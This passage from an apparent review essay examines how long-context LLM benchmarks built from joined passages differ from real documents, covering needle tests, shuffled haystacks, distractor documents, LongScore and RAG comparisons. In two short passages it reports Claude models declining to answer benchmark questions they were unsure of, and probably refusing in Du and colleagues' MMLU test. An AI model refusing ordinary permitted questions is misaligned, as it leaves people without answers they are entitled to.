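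The gap is real, but two things complicate that explanation. The first is that a question about several people counts as correct only if every answer is right, so small differences in accuracy compound. Suppose a model finds each fact 99 percent of the time among essays and 91 percent of the time among biographies, with independent errors. The gap is 8 points when a question needs one fact, but 51 points when it needs ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent versus 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 39 percent). The gap can therefore grow even if the model relies no more on a shortcut.

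The other complication is that using essays removes similar sentences about other people as well as the matching style. The only sentence of the form "The hobby of ... is" among the essays is about the person in the question, so a model can find it from the word "hobby" alone. A set of 1,250 biographies may contain 1,250 such sentences, and the model has to match the full name.

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues used the same Qwen model, kept the context length and task fixed, and varied how often the other biographies mentioned the attribute in the question. Accuracy fell substantially as these mentions became more frequent, and it fell more when the model had to calculate an age difference than when it had to follow a pronoun. Some of the gap between biographies and essays is therefore probably due to competing mentions rather than coherence.

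Retrieval also depended on the kind of fact, with several of the smaller models finding birth dates more reliably than hobbies or universities. Needle tests like RULER's, in which the model must retrieve a "magic number", may therefore make retrieval look easier than it would be for facts expressed in words.

### Shuffling the haystack

*Context Rot*, a report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber that Chroma published in July 2025, varied the haystack itself. Chroma sells retrieval software and, as Greyling points out in *LLM Context Rot*, benefits from evidence that long contexts harm accuracy. But it released its code, so others can rerun the tests.

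The team tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models, at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. The haystacks were Paul Graham's essays and a set of research papers. The question for the essays was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The question for the papers was about which reranker (a program that reorders search results) people prefer for scientific material. Each question had eight handwritten needles, and the team put both sets in both haystacks.

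Among the essays, models did significantly better with the reranker needles than with the writing needles, which fits the idea that a needle is harder to find when it blends in. Models should then have done better with the writing needles among the papers, but they scored about the same with both sets. Hong and colleagues call the effect non-uniform and say that two topics are too few for a general conclusion.

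The team's data don't rule out a simpler explanation, that blending in lowers performance by the same amount in both haystacks. The reranker needles were somewhat closer in meaning to their question than the writing needles were to theirs, with similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.83 against 0.45 to 0.78, so they may have been easier to find everywhere. Call that advantage *e* and the drop in performance from blending in *b*. The reranker needles should then lead by *e* + *b* among essays, where the writing needles blend in, and by *e* − *b* among papers, where the reranker needles do. If *e* and *b* are about equal, the reranker needles should have a large lead among essays and none among papers, which is what the team found.

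The shuffling experiment, which produced a clearer result, compared haystacks where each essay or paper kept its natural flow with haystacks where all the sentences were in random order, which kept the topic but removed the logic. Across all 18 models and every combination of needle and haystack, performance was better in the shuffled text. Hong and colleagues had expected a needle to stand out more in orderly text because it would interrupt an argument.

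The difference seems to have been small, but it was consistent across models, which is more impressive than its size. Hong and colleagues show it in a chart and give no number in the text, while *P6* (2025), a set of notes on a talk by Hong, describes the models as doing "slightly better" on shuffled text.

The closest thing to an independent replication uses court opinions. *Beyond the Haystack* (Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on US opinions published after July 1, 2024, later than the models' training cutoffs. The task was to determine whether the court had affirmed or reversed a decision, whether the text mentioned a certain author and whether it cited a certain case. These facts were part of the original opinions rather than inserted for the test. Without the text, the models scored about 50 percent, which is chance level.

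A complete shuffle raised accuracy for all five models by 9 to 15 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 72 to 87 percent. Shuffling only within small neighborhoods lowered every model's accuracy by 10 to 13 points, and GPT-4o fell to 61 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors increased with document length about three times as fast in the original text as in the fully shuffled text. The samples were small (62 opinions for each of two tasks and 100 for the third), the models date from 2024, and the questions had only two possible answers. Still, the study supports Chroma's finding about complete shuffling, and the effect is larger than the one Chroma found.

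Joined passages may not be easier to the same degree as either team's shuffled text, because they are much less disordered. Each article stays in order, and the text breaks only where one article ends and another begins. The court opinions also show that a little disorder can hurt performance while total disorder helps, so the effect of joining passages can't be estimated by interpolating between ordered and shuffled text. Chroma's orderly haystack was itself a series of separate essays or papers, so neither of its conditions resembled a single long work.

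These tests also cover only facts that can still be found after the text is shuffled. Putting a novel's sentences in random order would make it impossible to answer a question about how the heroine's opinion changes over the book.

Chat histories are a more natural kind of joined text, because each conversation usually starts afresh. Chroma tested 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of such histories, once with about 113,000 tokens of history and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 was given the full history and asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. The Claude models had the largest gap between the two versions, mostly because they declined to answer when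 they were unsure.

### When the question repeats the evidence

In many benchmarks, a model can find the relevant passage by looking for words from the question. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a needle test that prevents this. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The answer is Yuki because the opera house is in Dresden, but the question and needle share no useful words. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles depend on common sense, such as knowing that vegans don't eat fish.

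The haystack consists of random snippets, each under 250 tokens, from ten books. The team removed sentences with words too close to those in the questions, and used a language model to flag anything that might count as a second correct answer. Because joining passages can create false links between them as well as remove true ones, most needles begin with a phrase such as "Actually," so that a model doesn't connect the new character with the previous snippet's subject.

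Modarressi and colleagues measured what share of a question's words also occur in the relevant text. The share is 91 percent for the original needle test, 81 percent for RULER's question-answering tasks and 7 percent for NoLiMa. It is highest, at 97 percent, for ∞Bench's questions about novels, but there the team compared each question with the entire book. Almost any novel contains common words and its main characters' names somewhere, so the 97 percent doesn't show that the question's words occur near the evidence, or that realistic questions are the easiest to match.

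Each model's base score measures how well the model can make the connection in contexts of 250 to 1,000 tokens, where there is little to search through. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Advertised window | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
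| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 1 million | 94.4 | 68.2 | 48.4 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 million | 89.4 | 64.7 | 41.0 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 87.5 | 61.7 | 29.8 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 81.7 | 35.5 | 21.6 | – |

Of the 13 models in the main experiment, 11 had lost more than half of their base score by 32,000 tokens. The exceptions were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Letting models reason in writing before answering improved the results but did not prevent the decline, particularly beyond 16,000 tokens. On the harder questions, the length of the context mattered more than the needle's position in it.

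GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, did better than its predecessors, so newer models may well have narrowed the gap further. Kinderman and colleagues report that Nemotron-3-Nano, a small 2026 model from Nvidia, still becomes sharply less accurate on NoLiMa as the context grows to 128,000 tokens. That result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are much larger.

Hong and colleagues object that NoLiMa tests two abilities at once, since 72.4 percent of its pairs require outside knowledge, such as the location of a museum. The objection is fair, but it can't explain why accuracy declines with length, because a question about the Semper Opera House requires the same outside knowledge at 1,000 tokens as at 32,000. Chroma's own test varied how closely the needle's wording resembled the question, without requiring outside knowledge. Accuracy again fell faster with length when the resemblance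 was weaker.

Matching words can also mislead. In another experiment, Modarressi and colleagues added a sentence saying that the daily newspaper had an article about Dresden, or whatever the question mentioned. The sentence was irrelevant to the answer but severely reduced accuracy. When they instead made the question share words with the needle, the task became much easier. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that models also rely heavily on pattern matching in existing tests of code understanding. On a new task with unpredictable operations, median accuracy fell by 93 percent as the relevant code approached the middle of the input, compared with 53 percent on an older test.

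### Answering a two-passage question from one passage

Because joined passages stand alone, a model may not need all the gold ones. A well-known example from HotpotQA asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The intended reasoning has two steps:

1. One gold paragraph states that the reserve protects the habitat of the bonobo.
2. The other states that people formerly called the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee.

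But of the ten paragraphs in the context, only the second gold paragraph is about an animal, and it gives the animal's former name. A model can answer "pygmy chimpanzee" from that paragraph without finding out what the reserve protects.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that considered each paragraph separately and so could not combine two of them. On HotpotQA it scored 67 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, about as well as the best models of the time designed to combine paragraphs. People who did not see all the paragraphs needed for the intended reasoning still answered more than 80 percent of the questions. The models are obsolete, but LongBench and UNREAL later put the same questions in longer contexts.

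Lengthening the context can weaken this shortcut. If the builder adds hundreds of Wikipedia articles, some will probably be about other animals with former names, and the model will need the paragraph about the reserve to choose among them. A model that relied on the shortcut would then lose accuracy as the text grew. This drop would look like trouble with length, but it would occur because the question now requires both passages.

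MuSiQue filters out pairs whose second step can be answered without the first, to prevent this shortcut. For the bonobo item, the check would hide the animal's name and ask for the former name of an unspecified animal. If a model still answered "pygmy chimpanzee", the pair would be rejected. The dataset's unanswerable versions can also expose the shortcut. If the paragraph on the reserve were removed, a model that still answered "pygmy chimpanzee" would have skipped a step.

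Trivedi and colleagues report that, with these precautions, a model restricted to single-step reasoning scored 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets. However, the filter could only catch shortcuts that its own models could use, and newer models may find others.

### Easier or harder than a real document?

Most of these effects make joined contexts easier than real documents, but they don't apply equally to every benchmark. Having independent passages helps models in nearly all of them. Odd-looking evidence mainly helps in needle tests, since the gold passages in LongBench and MuSiQue come from the same encyclopedia as the rest. Shared words and single-passage shortcuts help most in HotpotQA, because its question writers could see both paragraphs as they wrote and it originally had few distractors.

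Joining passages can also make the task harder in two ways. Joined passages of one kind can contain far more details that could be mistaken for the answer than a novel does. LongBioBench can include 1,250 birth dates, while *The Mysteries of Udolpho* has only one character named Valancourt. A joined context also lacks a plot or line of argument that might indicate where to look. Accuracy fell when researchers slightly shuffled court opinions, which suggests that models do use nearby text when it is intact.

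None of the experiments compares a long work with a version of it made by joining self-contained passages. One could do this by rewriting each chapter of a novel to stand alone, with names in place of pronouns and reminders of any earlier events it depends on, then shuffling the chapters and asking the same questions about both versions. The rewriting would add some words and repeat some evidence, but the facts and style would stay nearly the same.

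## Does it matter what the added text says?

Lengthening a context changes at least three things at once. Suppose a benchmark builder takes the invented question about who designed the library in the painter Ines Varga's native town, and adds 20 articles about other libraries. The model then has more tokens to process, the context names many other architects who might be the answer, and the two sentences the model needs move to new positions, probably farther apart. Any of these changes could lower accuracy. Twenty cake recipes of the same length would add the tokens and move the evidence but introduce no architects, so comparing accuracy on the two versions would show how much the content of the added text matters.

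### On-topic and off-topic documents

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with whole documents. It uses 270 human-written questions about 85 long PDFs, including academic papers, product manuals and financial reports. The model gets each question with its source document alone, with two or four distractors added, and with two or four filler documents added.

To find distractors, the team searched for documents on the same topic as each source. A language model rejected candidates that seemed to contain the answer, and a person checked the rest. The filler for each question consists of distractors chosen for other questions. Distractors and filler therefore come from the same pool, with the same range of lengths (10 to 40 pages), and differ mainly in their relation to the question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

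| Model | Source alone | Two distractors | Two filler documents | Four distractors | Four filler documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Adding four distractors lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points, while adding four filler documents lowered it by only 1.5. That 4.1-point gap is equal to 11 questions. With two added documents, the gap is 3.0 points, or eight questions. Pooled across both document counts, the gap has a p-value of 0.016, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about 1.6 percent of such experiments if topic made no difference.

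The other two models were less consistent. Gemini answered four more questions correctly with four distractors than with four filler documents, and Grok answered two more correctly with two distractors than with two filler documents. These reversals may well be chance, but they show how small the effect is. Luo and colleagues base their main claim on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied most between conditions. Choosing a model for that reason makes its p-value look stronger than it is. A simple correction for the choice among three models would raise it to 0.048, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05.

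Across the three models, adding four filler documents lowered scores by an average of 2.5 points, and making the documents on-topic lowered them by another 1.7. Luo and colleagues conclude that similarity of topic, rather than length, causes the loss, which fits the results for gpt-5-mini but not the average across the three models. The team ran each test only once and calls the result directional. None of the three models is among the leaders of late 2026, and nobody has yet run the same test with more than four added documents.

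The median context with two distractors also has 11 percent more characters than the median context with two filler documents, and 6 percent more with four of each. The extra length probably explains little of the gap for gpt-5-mini. Going from two filler documents to four added about 112,000 characters and lowered that model's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the extra 21,000 to 28,000 characters in the distractor contexts would lower it by half a point at most.

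The position of the source document also adds noise. A program places it at random among the other documents, in the same position for every model. But the program seems to draw a new position for each version of a question, so the source might come second among the distractors and fifth among the filler. These differences should average out over 270 questions, though they make a gap of a few points harder to measure.

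### Distractors chosen by a search system

In practice, the irrelevant documents a model reads often come from a search system. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave three models one passage containing the answer and a growing number of other passages, which were either retrieved by one of three search systems or sampled at random. Accuracy fell more when the passages came from a stronger search system. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. Presumably, stronger search systems also retrieve wrong passages that look more like answers.

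HaystackCraft, the benchmark introduced in *Haystack Engineering*, extends this test to multi-hop questions and full Wikipedia articles. It has 500 questions, four-fifths of them from MuSiQue and the rest from Natural Questions. The context for each question is built in four steps:

1. A search system ranks the nearly seven million articles in English Wikipedia by their relevance to the question.
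2. The builder includes all the gold articles, wherever they rank.
3. The builder adds the highest-ranked other articles until the context reaches its token limit, cutting the last one to fit.
4. The articles appear either in the search system's order or in random order.

Because the gold articles are always included, a better search system changes only which distractors the model reads and, when the articles are in ranked order, where the gold articles appear. It can't raise scores by finding more evidence.

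The benchmark compares sparse search, which matches words; dense search, which compares meanings; and a hybrid of the two. Each can be followed by graph-based reranking, which traces Wikipedia's links from the top results and moves up articles that are well connected to them. The table gives the average score of 12 models at 128,000 tokens, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. With only the gold articles, the average is 67.7.

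| Search system | Ranked order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 52.6 | 47.9 |
| Dense | 50.1 | 44.8 |
| Hybrid | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| Sparse, with graph-based reranking | 55.7 | 50.9 |
| Dense, with graph-based reranking | 53.7 | 49.7 |
| Hybrid, with graph-based reranking | 55.1 | 50.9 |

At this length, with the articles in ranked order, all 12 models scored lower with the dense system's distractors than with the sparse system's, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding. The hybrid found more of the gold articles than either of its components, but its distractors were not consistently harder. Graph-based reranking also improved the search results overall but made the contexts easier. Llama 3.1 70B gained the most, from 25.1 to 36.2 with the hybrid system, while OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, rose only from 67.9 to 70.1.

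Reranking still gains three to five points in the random-order column, where position doesn't depend on rank, so the benefit can't come only from moving the gold articles closer to the beginning. Which articles are added must also matter. *Haystack Engineering* attributes this to removing articles that resemble the question but have few links to the rest. Another possibility is that articles linked to the gold ones repeat some of the evidence, which would make a question easier without making the distractors less confusing.

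Order mattered about as much as the choice of search system. Ranked order beat random order by three to five points on average, perhaps because it tends to put gold articles near the start, where the "lost in the middle" effect would predict better performance. The gap varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B scored 49.0 in ranked order and 34.7 in random order with the dense system, while o4-mini scored 67.6 and 67.2 with the sparse system. A benchmark that shuffles its passages, as LongBench does, would therefore understate how well Gemma handles ordinary search results.

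In a separate experiment, the models influenced which distractors they received. After reading the context, a model summarized its findings and rewrote the question, and the search system used the new question to choose the next set of articles. When asked what body of water is near the place where John Dury died, Gemma 3 12B mistook his birthplace, Edinburgh, for the place of his death. It then added Edinburgh to the question, which made the search favor more articles about the wrong city, and answered "the Firth of Forth".

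*Haystack Engineering* presents such errors as a reason models do poorly over several rounds, but they can't be the main reason GPT-5 mini does. At 128,000 tokens, its score fell from 72.5 with one round to 40.7 with three. With no distractors at all, it fell from 79.9 to 40.8. The extra rounds alone caused most of the drop, in some cases because the model turned an open question into a yes/no or multiple-choice one.

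### Length without distraction

MUDDLE's filler and HaystackCraft's distractors are real text, which a model might mistake for evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that possibility in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models could already solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the beginning, where it should be easy to find.

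Their four tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50 variables, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval). The researchers used Paul Graham's essays as filler in one version and blank space in another. In a third, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which stayed far apart. In a fourth, they put the blank space before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 8B's score fell when they added 30,000 tokens.

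| Task | Accuracy with no filler | Essays between | Blank space between | Masked filler between | Blank space before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

The first row nearly separates the three causes. With blank space before the evidence, nothing confuses the model and the evidence is next to the question, yet accuracy falls by 20 points. Moving the blank space between the evidence and the question lowers accuracy by another 28 points, which is an effect of position. Replacing the blank space with essays lowers it by 37 more, which is an effect of content. On MMLU, the model loses about 20 points in every version, so distance and content have little further effect.

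In the masked version, the model cannot attend to any of the filler, so the test mainly measures the effect of the distance between evidence and question, not the amount of text. Masking hurt performance more than visible blank space in the same place on all four tasks, though the difference was large only on GSM8K and HumanEval. Perhaps the model had rarely encountered such gaps in training.

To measure retrieval, Du and colleagues asked the models to copy out the evidence and question word for word. Llama did this perfectly for 97 percent of the MMLU problems, both with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays, although the essays lowered its accuracy in answering the problems by 24 points. On the variables task, however, exact copying fell from 100 to 83 percent. Because copying was tested in a separate run, the results show that the model could retrieve the evidence when told to, but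 not that it did so when asked only for the answer.

The team's remedy uses this ability by having the model first copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from the copy alone in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised the GSM8K score of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained up to four points on RULER's question-answering tasks.

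Larger commercial models mostly lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and none on the variables task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K and lost less than 4 on any other task. But Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so Claude probably often refused to answer or answered in a form that the grader rejected. Du and colleagues didn't test whether these commercial models could copy out the evidence, partly because the models sometimes refused, so the claim about perfect retrieval is based only on Llama and Mistral.

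### Why was length so cheap in MUDDLE?

Adding four filler documents lowered the scores of MUDDLE's models by 1.5 to 3.7 points, while adding 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered Llama's by up to 48 in Du and colleagues' study. The starting lengths probably explain part of this difference. MUDDLE's median source document has about 116,000 characters, or roughly 29,000 tokens, so a model that reads the source alone already has a context about as long as the longest in Du and colleagues' study. With essays as filler, Llama had lost 21 of its eventual 24 points on MMLU by 7,500 tokens. MUDDLE would not detect a loss of this kind because its baseline scores would already include it.

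The models also differ. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are small models from 2024 or earlier, and the losses of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are much closer to those in MUDDLE. Gpt-5-mini and gemini-3.5-flash also reasoned before answering. They may have restated the evidence while reasoning, which would have worked much like Du and colleagues' remedy. Nobody has changed the starting length, the model and the task one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference. MUDDLE's weak length effect is compatible with the other study, but it suggests that results for small models greatly overstate what a capable model loses when a long context gets longer.

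GPT-4.1, a more capable model, also shows a large early loss in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026), but length may not be the cause. When Dhara and Sheth added unrelated passages to grow contexts from 256 to 2,048 tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 30.5 percent on HotpotQA, but only from 63.5 to 57.0 percent on the single-passage questions of SQuAD. They attribute the difference to multi-hop reasoning. However, they kept only one stretch of up to 256 tokens from each original context, chosen because it contained the answer. For a two-passage question, this could easily leave out the other gold passage. The drop on HotpotQA may therefore come from the loss of a single-passage shortcut, as in the bonobo example.

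### Separating ability from loss

A model's average score on long contexts also depends on how well it does the task on short ones. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, separate the two with a measure called LongScore. They first calculate a model's base ability, which is its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. LongScore is then the relative change from that base at a longer length *l*:

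- base ability = (S₂ₖ + S₄ₖ + S₆ₖ) / 3
- LongScore at length *l* = (S*ₗ* − base ability) / base ability

A model whose score falls from 60 on short contexts to 45 at 64,000 tokens has a LongScore of −25 percent, as does one that falls from 40 to 30. The table compares four open models on the benchmark's eight tasks, which include question answering, summarizing, retrieval and counting.

| Model | Base ability | Average score, 8,000–128,000 tokens | Average LongScore |
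|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The average scores put the models in the same order as their base abilities, so we learn little from them about long contexts in particular. By LongScore, Llama 3.1 8B comes first and Qwen2.5 14B last. LongScore is useful for comparing methods of extending a model's context window, but it is a poor guide to which model to use, because Llama 3.2 1B ranks second despite having by far the lowest scores. Yang and colleagues also warn that LongScore fluctuates when base ability is low, since a change of a point or two is then a large percentage.

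LongScore doesn't identify what causes a drop in performance. Most of the tasks lengthen a context by adding randomly chosen articles and shuffling everything. One example pads a paper on identifying languages with a paper on cancer. Longer contexts therefore have more tokens, more chance distractors and more widely scattered evidence, all of which affect the score.

A builder could get around this by combining the formula with MUDDLE's design. With gpt-5-mini's score on the source alone as the base, its relative loss is 7.3 percent with four distractors and 2.0 percent with four filler documents. The two losses are more informative than a single LongScore, although the base already includes whatever the model loses on a 29,000-token document.

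### Relying too much on the supplied text

The harm that added text does also depends on how a model was trained. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an open model released in November, describes how the company extended the model's context window. Natural documents of 128,000 tokens or more are scarce, so Yandex relied heavily on synthetic data, such as questions about whole books and collections of legal documents. When the supplied documents answered every question in the synthetic data, the model came to rely too much on supplied documents.

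Yandex measured this with factual questions that a model might answer from memory. In one condition, the model saw four example questions with answers, followed by the target question. In the other, the same examples came with documents that supported their answers, and the target question came with related documents that did not contain its answer. The model's score was 30 to 40 percent lower in the second condition, although ideally the useless documents would have made no difference. A model that answered 60 percent of the questions from memory would fall to between 36 and 42 percent. After Yandex added training questions with irrelevant context, the relative drop shrank to 10 percent.

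The synthetic data had meanwhile improved the model's scores on standard long-context benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly supply a text that contains the answer, so a model can score well by trusting whatever it is given. The no-context test would not reveal the problem either, because it removes the documents. In Yandex's test, a model must recognize when a text is on the right topic but insufficient, and use its own knowledge instead. MUDDLE, by contrast, instructs the model to answer only from the documents or reply that they don't contain the answer.

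The examples in Yandex's test may account for some of the drop. In the condition with documents, the answers to all four examples come from the accompanying text, so a model could reasonably infer that the fifth answer should too. The documents also make the prompt longer, and the test has no version with off-topic documents of the same length. It therefore can't show whether the topic of the added text misled the model or whether unrelated text would have caused the same drop.

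## Do joined passages bias comparisons of long context with retrieval?

Researchers often use long-context benchmarks to compare RAG with giving a model the full input. Unlike a novel, which exists before anyone asks about it, a joined context is made from passages that somebody selected for the question. In ordinary use, a search system would select them.

### The retrieval step inside a joined context

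Nobody can give a model all of Wikipedia, so a person asking a HotpotQA question outside a benchmark needs a search system to choose, say, 20 articles. The model can then read all 20, or a second search can reduce them to a few passages. In a benchmark, the builder makes the first selection, and does it better than a search system would by always including the gold passages. Li and colleagues therefore use the term "long context RAG" for giving a model all of the selected text. HaystackCraft makes the search step explicit by filling its contexts with a search system's top results.

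*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work this saves in a test on 609 news articles. With full input, each question comes with all its gold articles and 20 others drawn at random, so the builder has already discarded about 96 percent of the collection. The RAG system has to search all 609 articles, cut into 6,296 chunks. Banerjee and colleagues warn that the test does not compare the two methods directly.

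Li and colleagues' own comparison is fairer because their RAG system searched only the context supplied with each question. But searching within a supplied text can lose evidence and can't add any, so any gain in accuracy comes from removing noise. If the search keeps each gold passage 90 percent of the time, independently, it keeps both passages for a two-passage question only 81 percent of the time.

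The same is true of a search within a novel. But with joined contexts, full input is possible only because of the earlier selection. Their distractors may also be harder for the second search to rule out, because the builder often chose them for their similarity to the question.

### Cutting the text again

A RAG system usually divides a text into chunks of at most a few hundred words. Li and colleagues argue that cutting up an already assembled context breaks its continuity and can bias a comparison against RAG. On the question about Anthony Ukpo, for example, the RAG system identified Nigeria but did not retrieve its debt-to-GDP ratio. The search may have missed the sentence containing the ratio, or chunking may have separated the ratio from any mention of Nigeria.

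Chunks also lose information about the document they came from. Banerjee and colleagues combined each QASPER paper with ten others and added a clue to each question, such as the first author's surname, to show which paper it was about. But a paragraph from the middle of a paper seldom includes the author's name. One remedy they tested was to put the title and abstract back around the retrieved paragraphs.

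These problems explain why RAG fails, but not why it would fail more often on joined passages. Encyclopedia articles mostly stand alone, so splitting them into chunks should do less damage than splitting a novel.

Li and colleagues' choice of search system, RAPTOR, is a better reason to suspect a bias. RAPTOR groups similar chunks from anywhere in the text, has a language model summarize each group, then groups and summarizes the summaries. It searches both the summaries and the original chunks. In a joined context, one group can contain sentences about different people from unrelated articles, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting summaries may be less meaningful.

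They chose RAPTOR because it did best on their smaller sample, answering 38.5 percent of questions correctly. Three systems that searched plain chunks answered 20 to 22 percent correctly. The choice of search system therefore made a difference of about 17 points, more than twice the gap they later found between RAG and full input.

### The comparison on 13,628 questions

Li and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-4o could answer without the context, then had the same model answer the rest with full input and with RAG. It answered 56.3 percent correctly with full input and 49.0 percent with RAG. The table shows four of the 12 datasets, followed by totals for three groups of sources.

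| Source | Questions | Correct, full input | Correct, RAG | Lead of full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1,113 | 876 (78.7%) | 723 (65.0%) | 13.7 points |
| NarrativeQA | 1,880 | 558 (29.7%) | 405 (21.5%) | 8.1 points |
| QASPER | 2,674 | 884 (33.1%) | 863 (32.3%) | 0.8 points |
| MultiDoc2Dial | 158 | 14 (8.9%) | 38 (24.1%) | −15.2 points |
| *All four Wikipedia sets* | 4,185 | 2,480 (59.3%) | 1,955 (46.7%) | 12.5 points |
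| *Books, film scripts and stories (three sets)* | 5,474 | 3,314 (60.5%) | 2,863 (52.3%) | 8.2 points |
| *The other five sets* | 3,969 | 1,882 (47.4%) | 1,865 (47.0%) | 0.4 points |

Full input's lead over RAG is largest on the padded Wikipedia sets, as we would expect if padding biased the comparison against RAG. But the lead is also large on the unpadded stories. If the lead on the Wikipedia sets were only as large as the lead on stories, full input's overall lead would fall from 7.3 points to 6.0.

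Even the extra four points on Wikipedia may have another cause, since three of the four sets consist of multi-hop questions, which are hard for any search system. But multi-hop questions are probably not the whole explanation either, because full input led by 13.7 points on the fourth set, Natural Questions, where most questions need only one passage.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, which makes the results for free-text answers unreliable. On QASPER, the two methods nearly tied, with 517 questions that only full input got right and 496 that only RAG got right. On MultiDoc2Dial, a set based on dialogues, the references are long and few answers from either method matched them. Li and colleagues also used a looser measure, which, when neither answer matches exactly, credits the method whose answer shares more words with the reference. By that measure,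 full input did better on 65 MultiDoc2Dial questions and RAG on 58, which reverses the exact-match result. Their conclusion that RAG has an advantage in dialogue is therefore weakly supported.

The paper is also inconsistent about the Wikipedia sets. Its discussion treats them as examples of low context relevance and warns of an unfair bias against RAG, but its conclusion lists Wikipedia articles, along with books, as "well-structured, dense contexts" suited to being read in full. The models read many articles joined together, most of them irrelevant to the question, though a single article may well be dense and well structured. The results on those sets support a narrower claim, that the model was better at coping with irrelevant text than RAPTOR was at finding the evidence in it.

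### The passkey example

An older experiment by a different team shows how easily a synthetic test can favor either method. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (Zhuowan Li, Cheng Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a needle test from ∞Bench with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The needle is a sentence such as "the passkey is 123456".

| Question | RAG | Full input |
|---|---|---|
| What is the passkey? | 80.34% | 65.25% |
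| What is the special token hidden inside the texts? | 4.58% | 69.32% |
| Which of two passkeys is larger, the first or the second? | 47.63% | 64.24% |

Changing "passkey" to "special token" in the question turned a 15-point lead for RAG into a 65-point lead for full input, with the same haystack. The search system ranked chunks by similarity to the question, and the new wording no longer shared the needle's distinctive word. On the third question, RAG did no better than guessing, which would score 50 percent.

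Gemini 1.5 Pro is long obsolete, but the weakness was in the search system. The example also shows that padding alone doesn't determine which method performs better, because the padding was equally irrelevant under both wordings.

The team concluded that real data were safer and used them for its main comparison. However, the datasets it counted as real included HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, for which it used LongBench's joined passages. On these three, Gemini scored 9 to 14 points higher with full input than with RAG. On two sets of ∞Bench questions about whole novels, the gap was 24 and 34 points. If padding were the main reason for RAG's losses, the gap should have been larger on the joined passages than on the novels.

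### Whole novels in SagaScale

SagaScale tests the same point on a larger scale. Du and colleagues chose 77 English novels, averaging more than 250,000 tokens, and 26 Chinese novels, averaging more than 320,000. Each novel is a single unified work. A language model first broke an encyclopedia's plot summary into short statements. A search system then found the three book passages most similar to each statement, and a model wrote multi-hop questions from the summary and the passages. In a hand check of 100 of the 1,124 final questions, 95 were fully correct.

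The novels contain no padding, and the way the questions were made should, if anything, help RAG, because a search system had already found passages related to them. Du and colleagues compared three methods:

- Simple RAG retrieves the three chunks of 512 tokens most similar to the question. This is about 0.6 percent of a 250,000-token novel.
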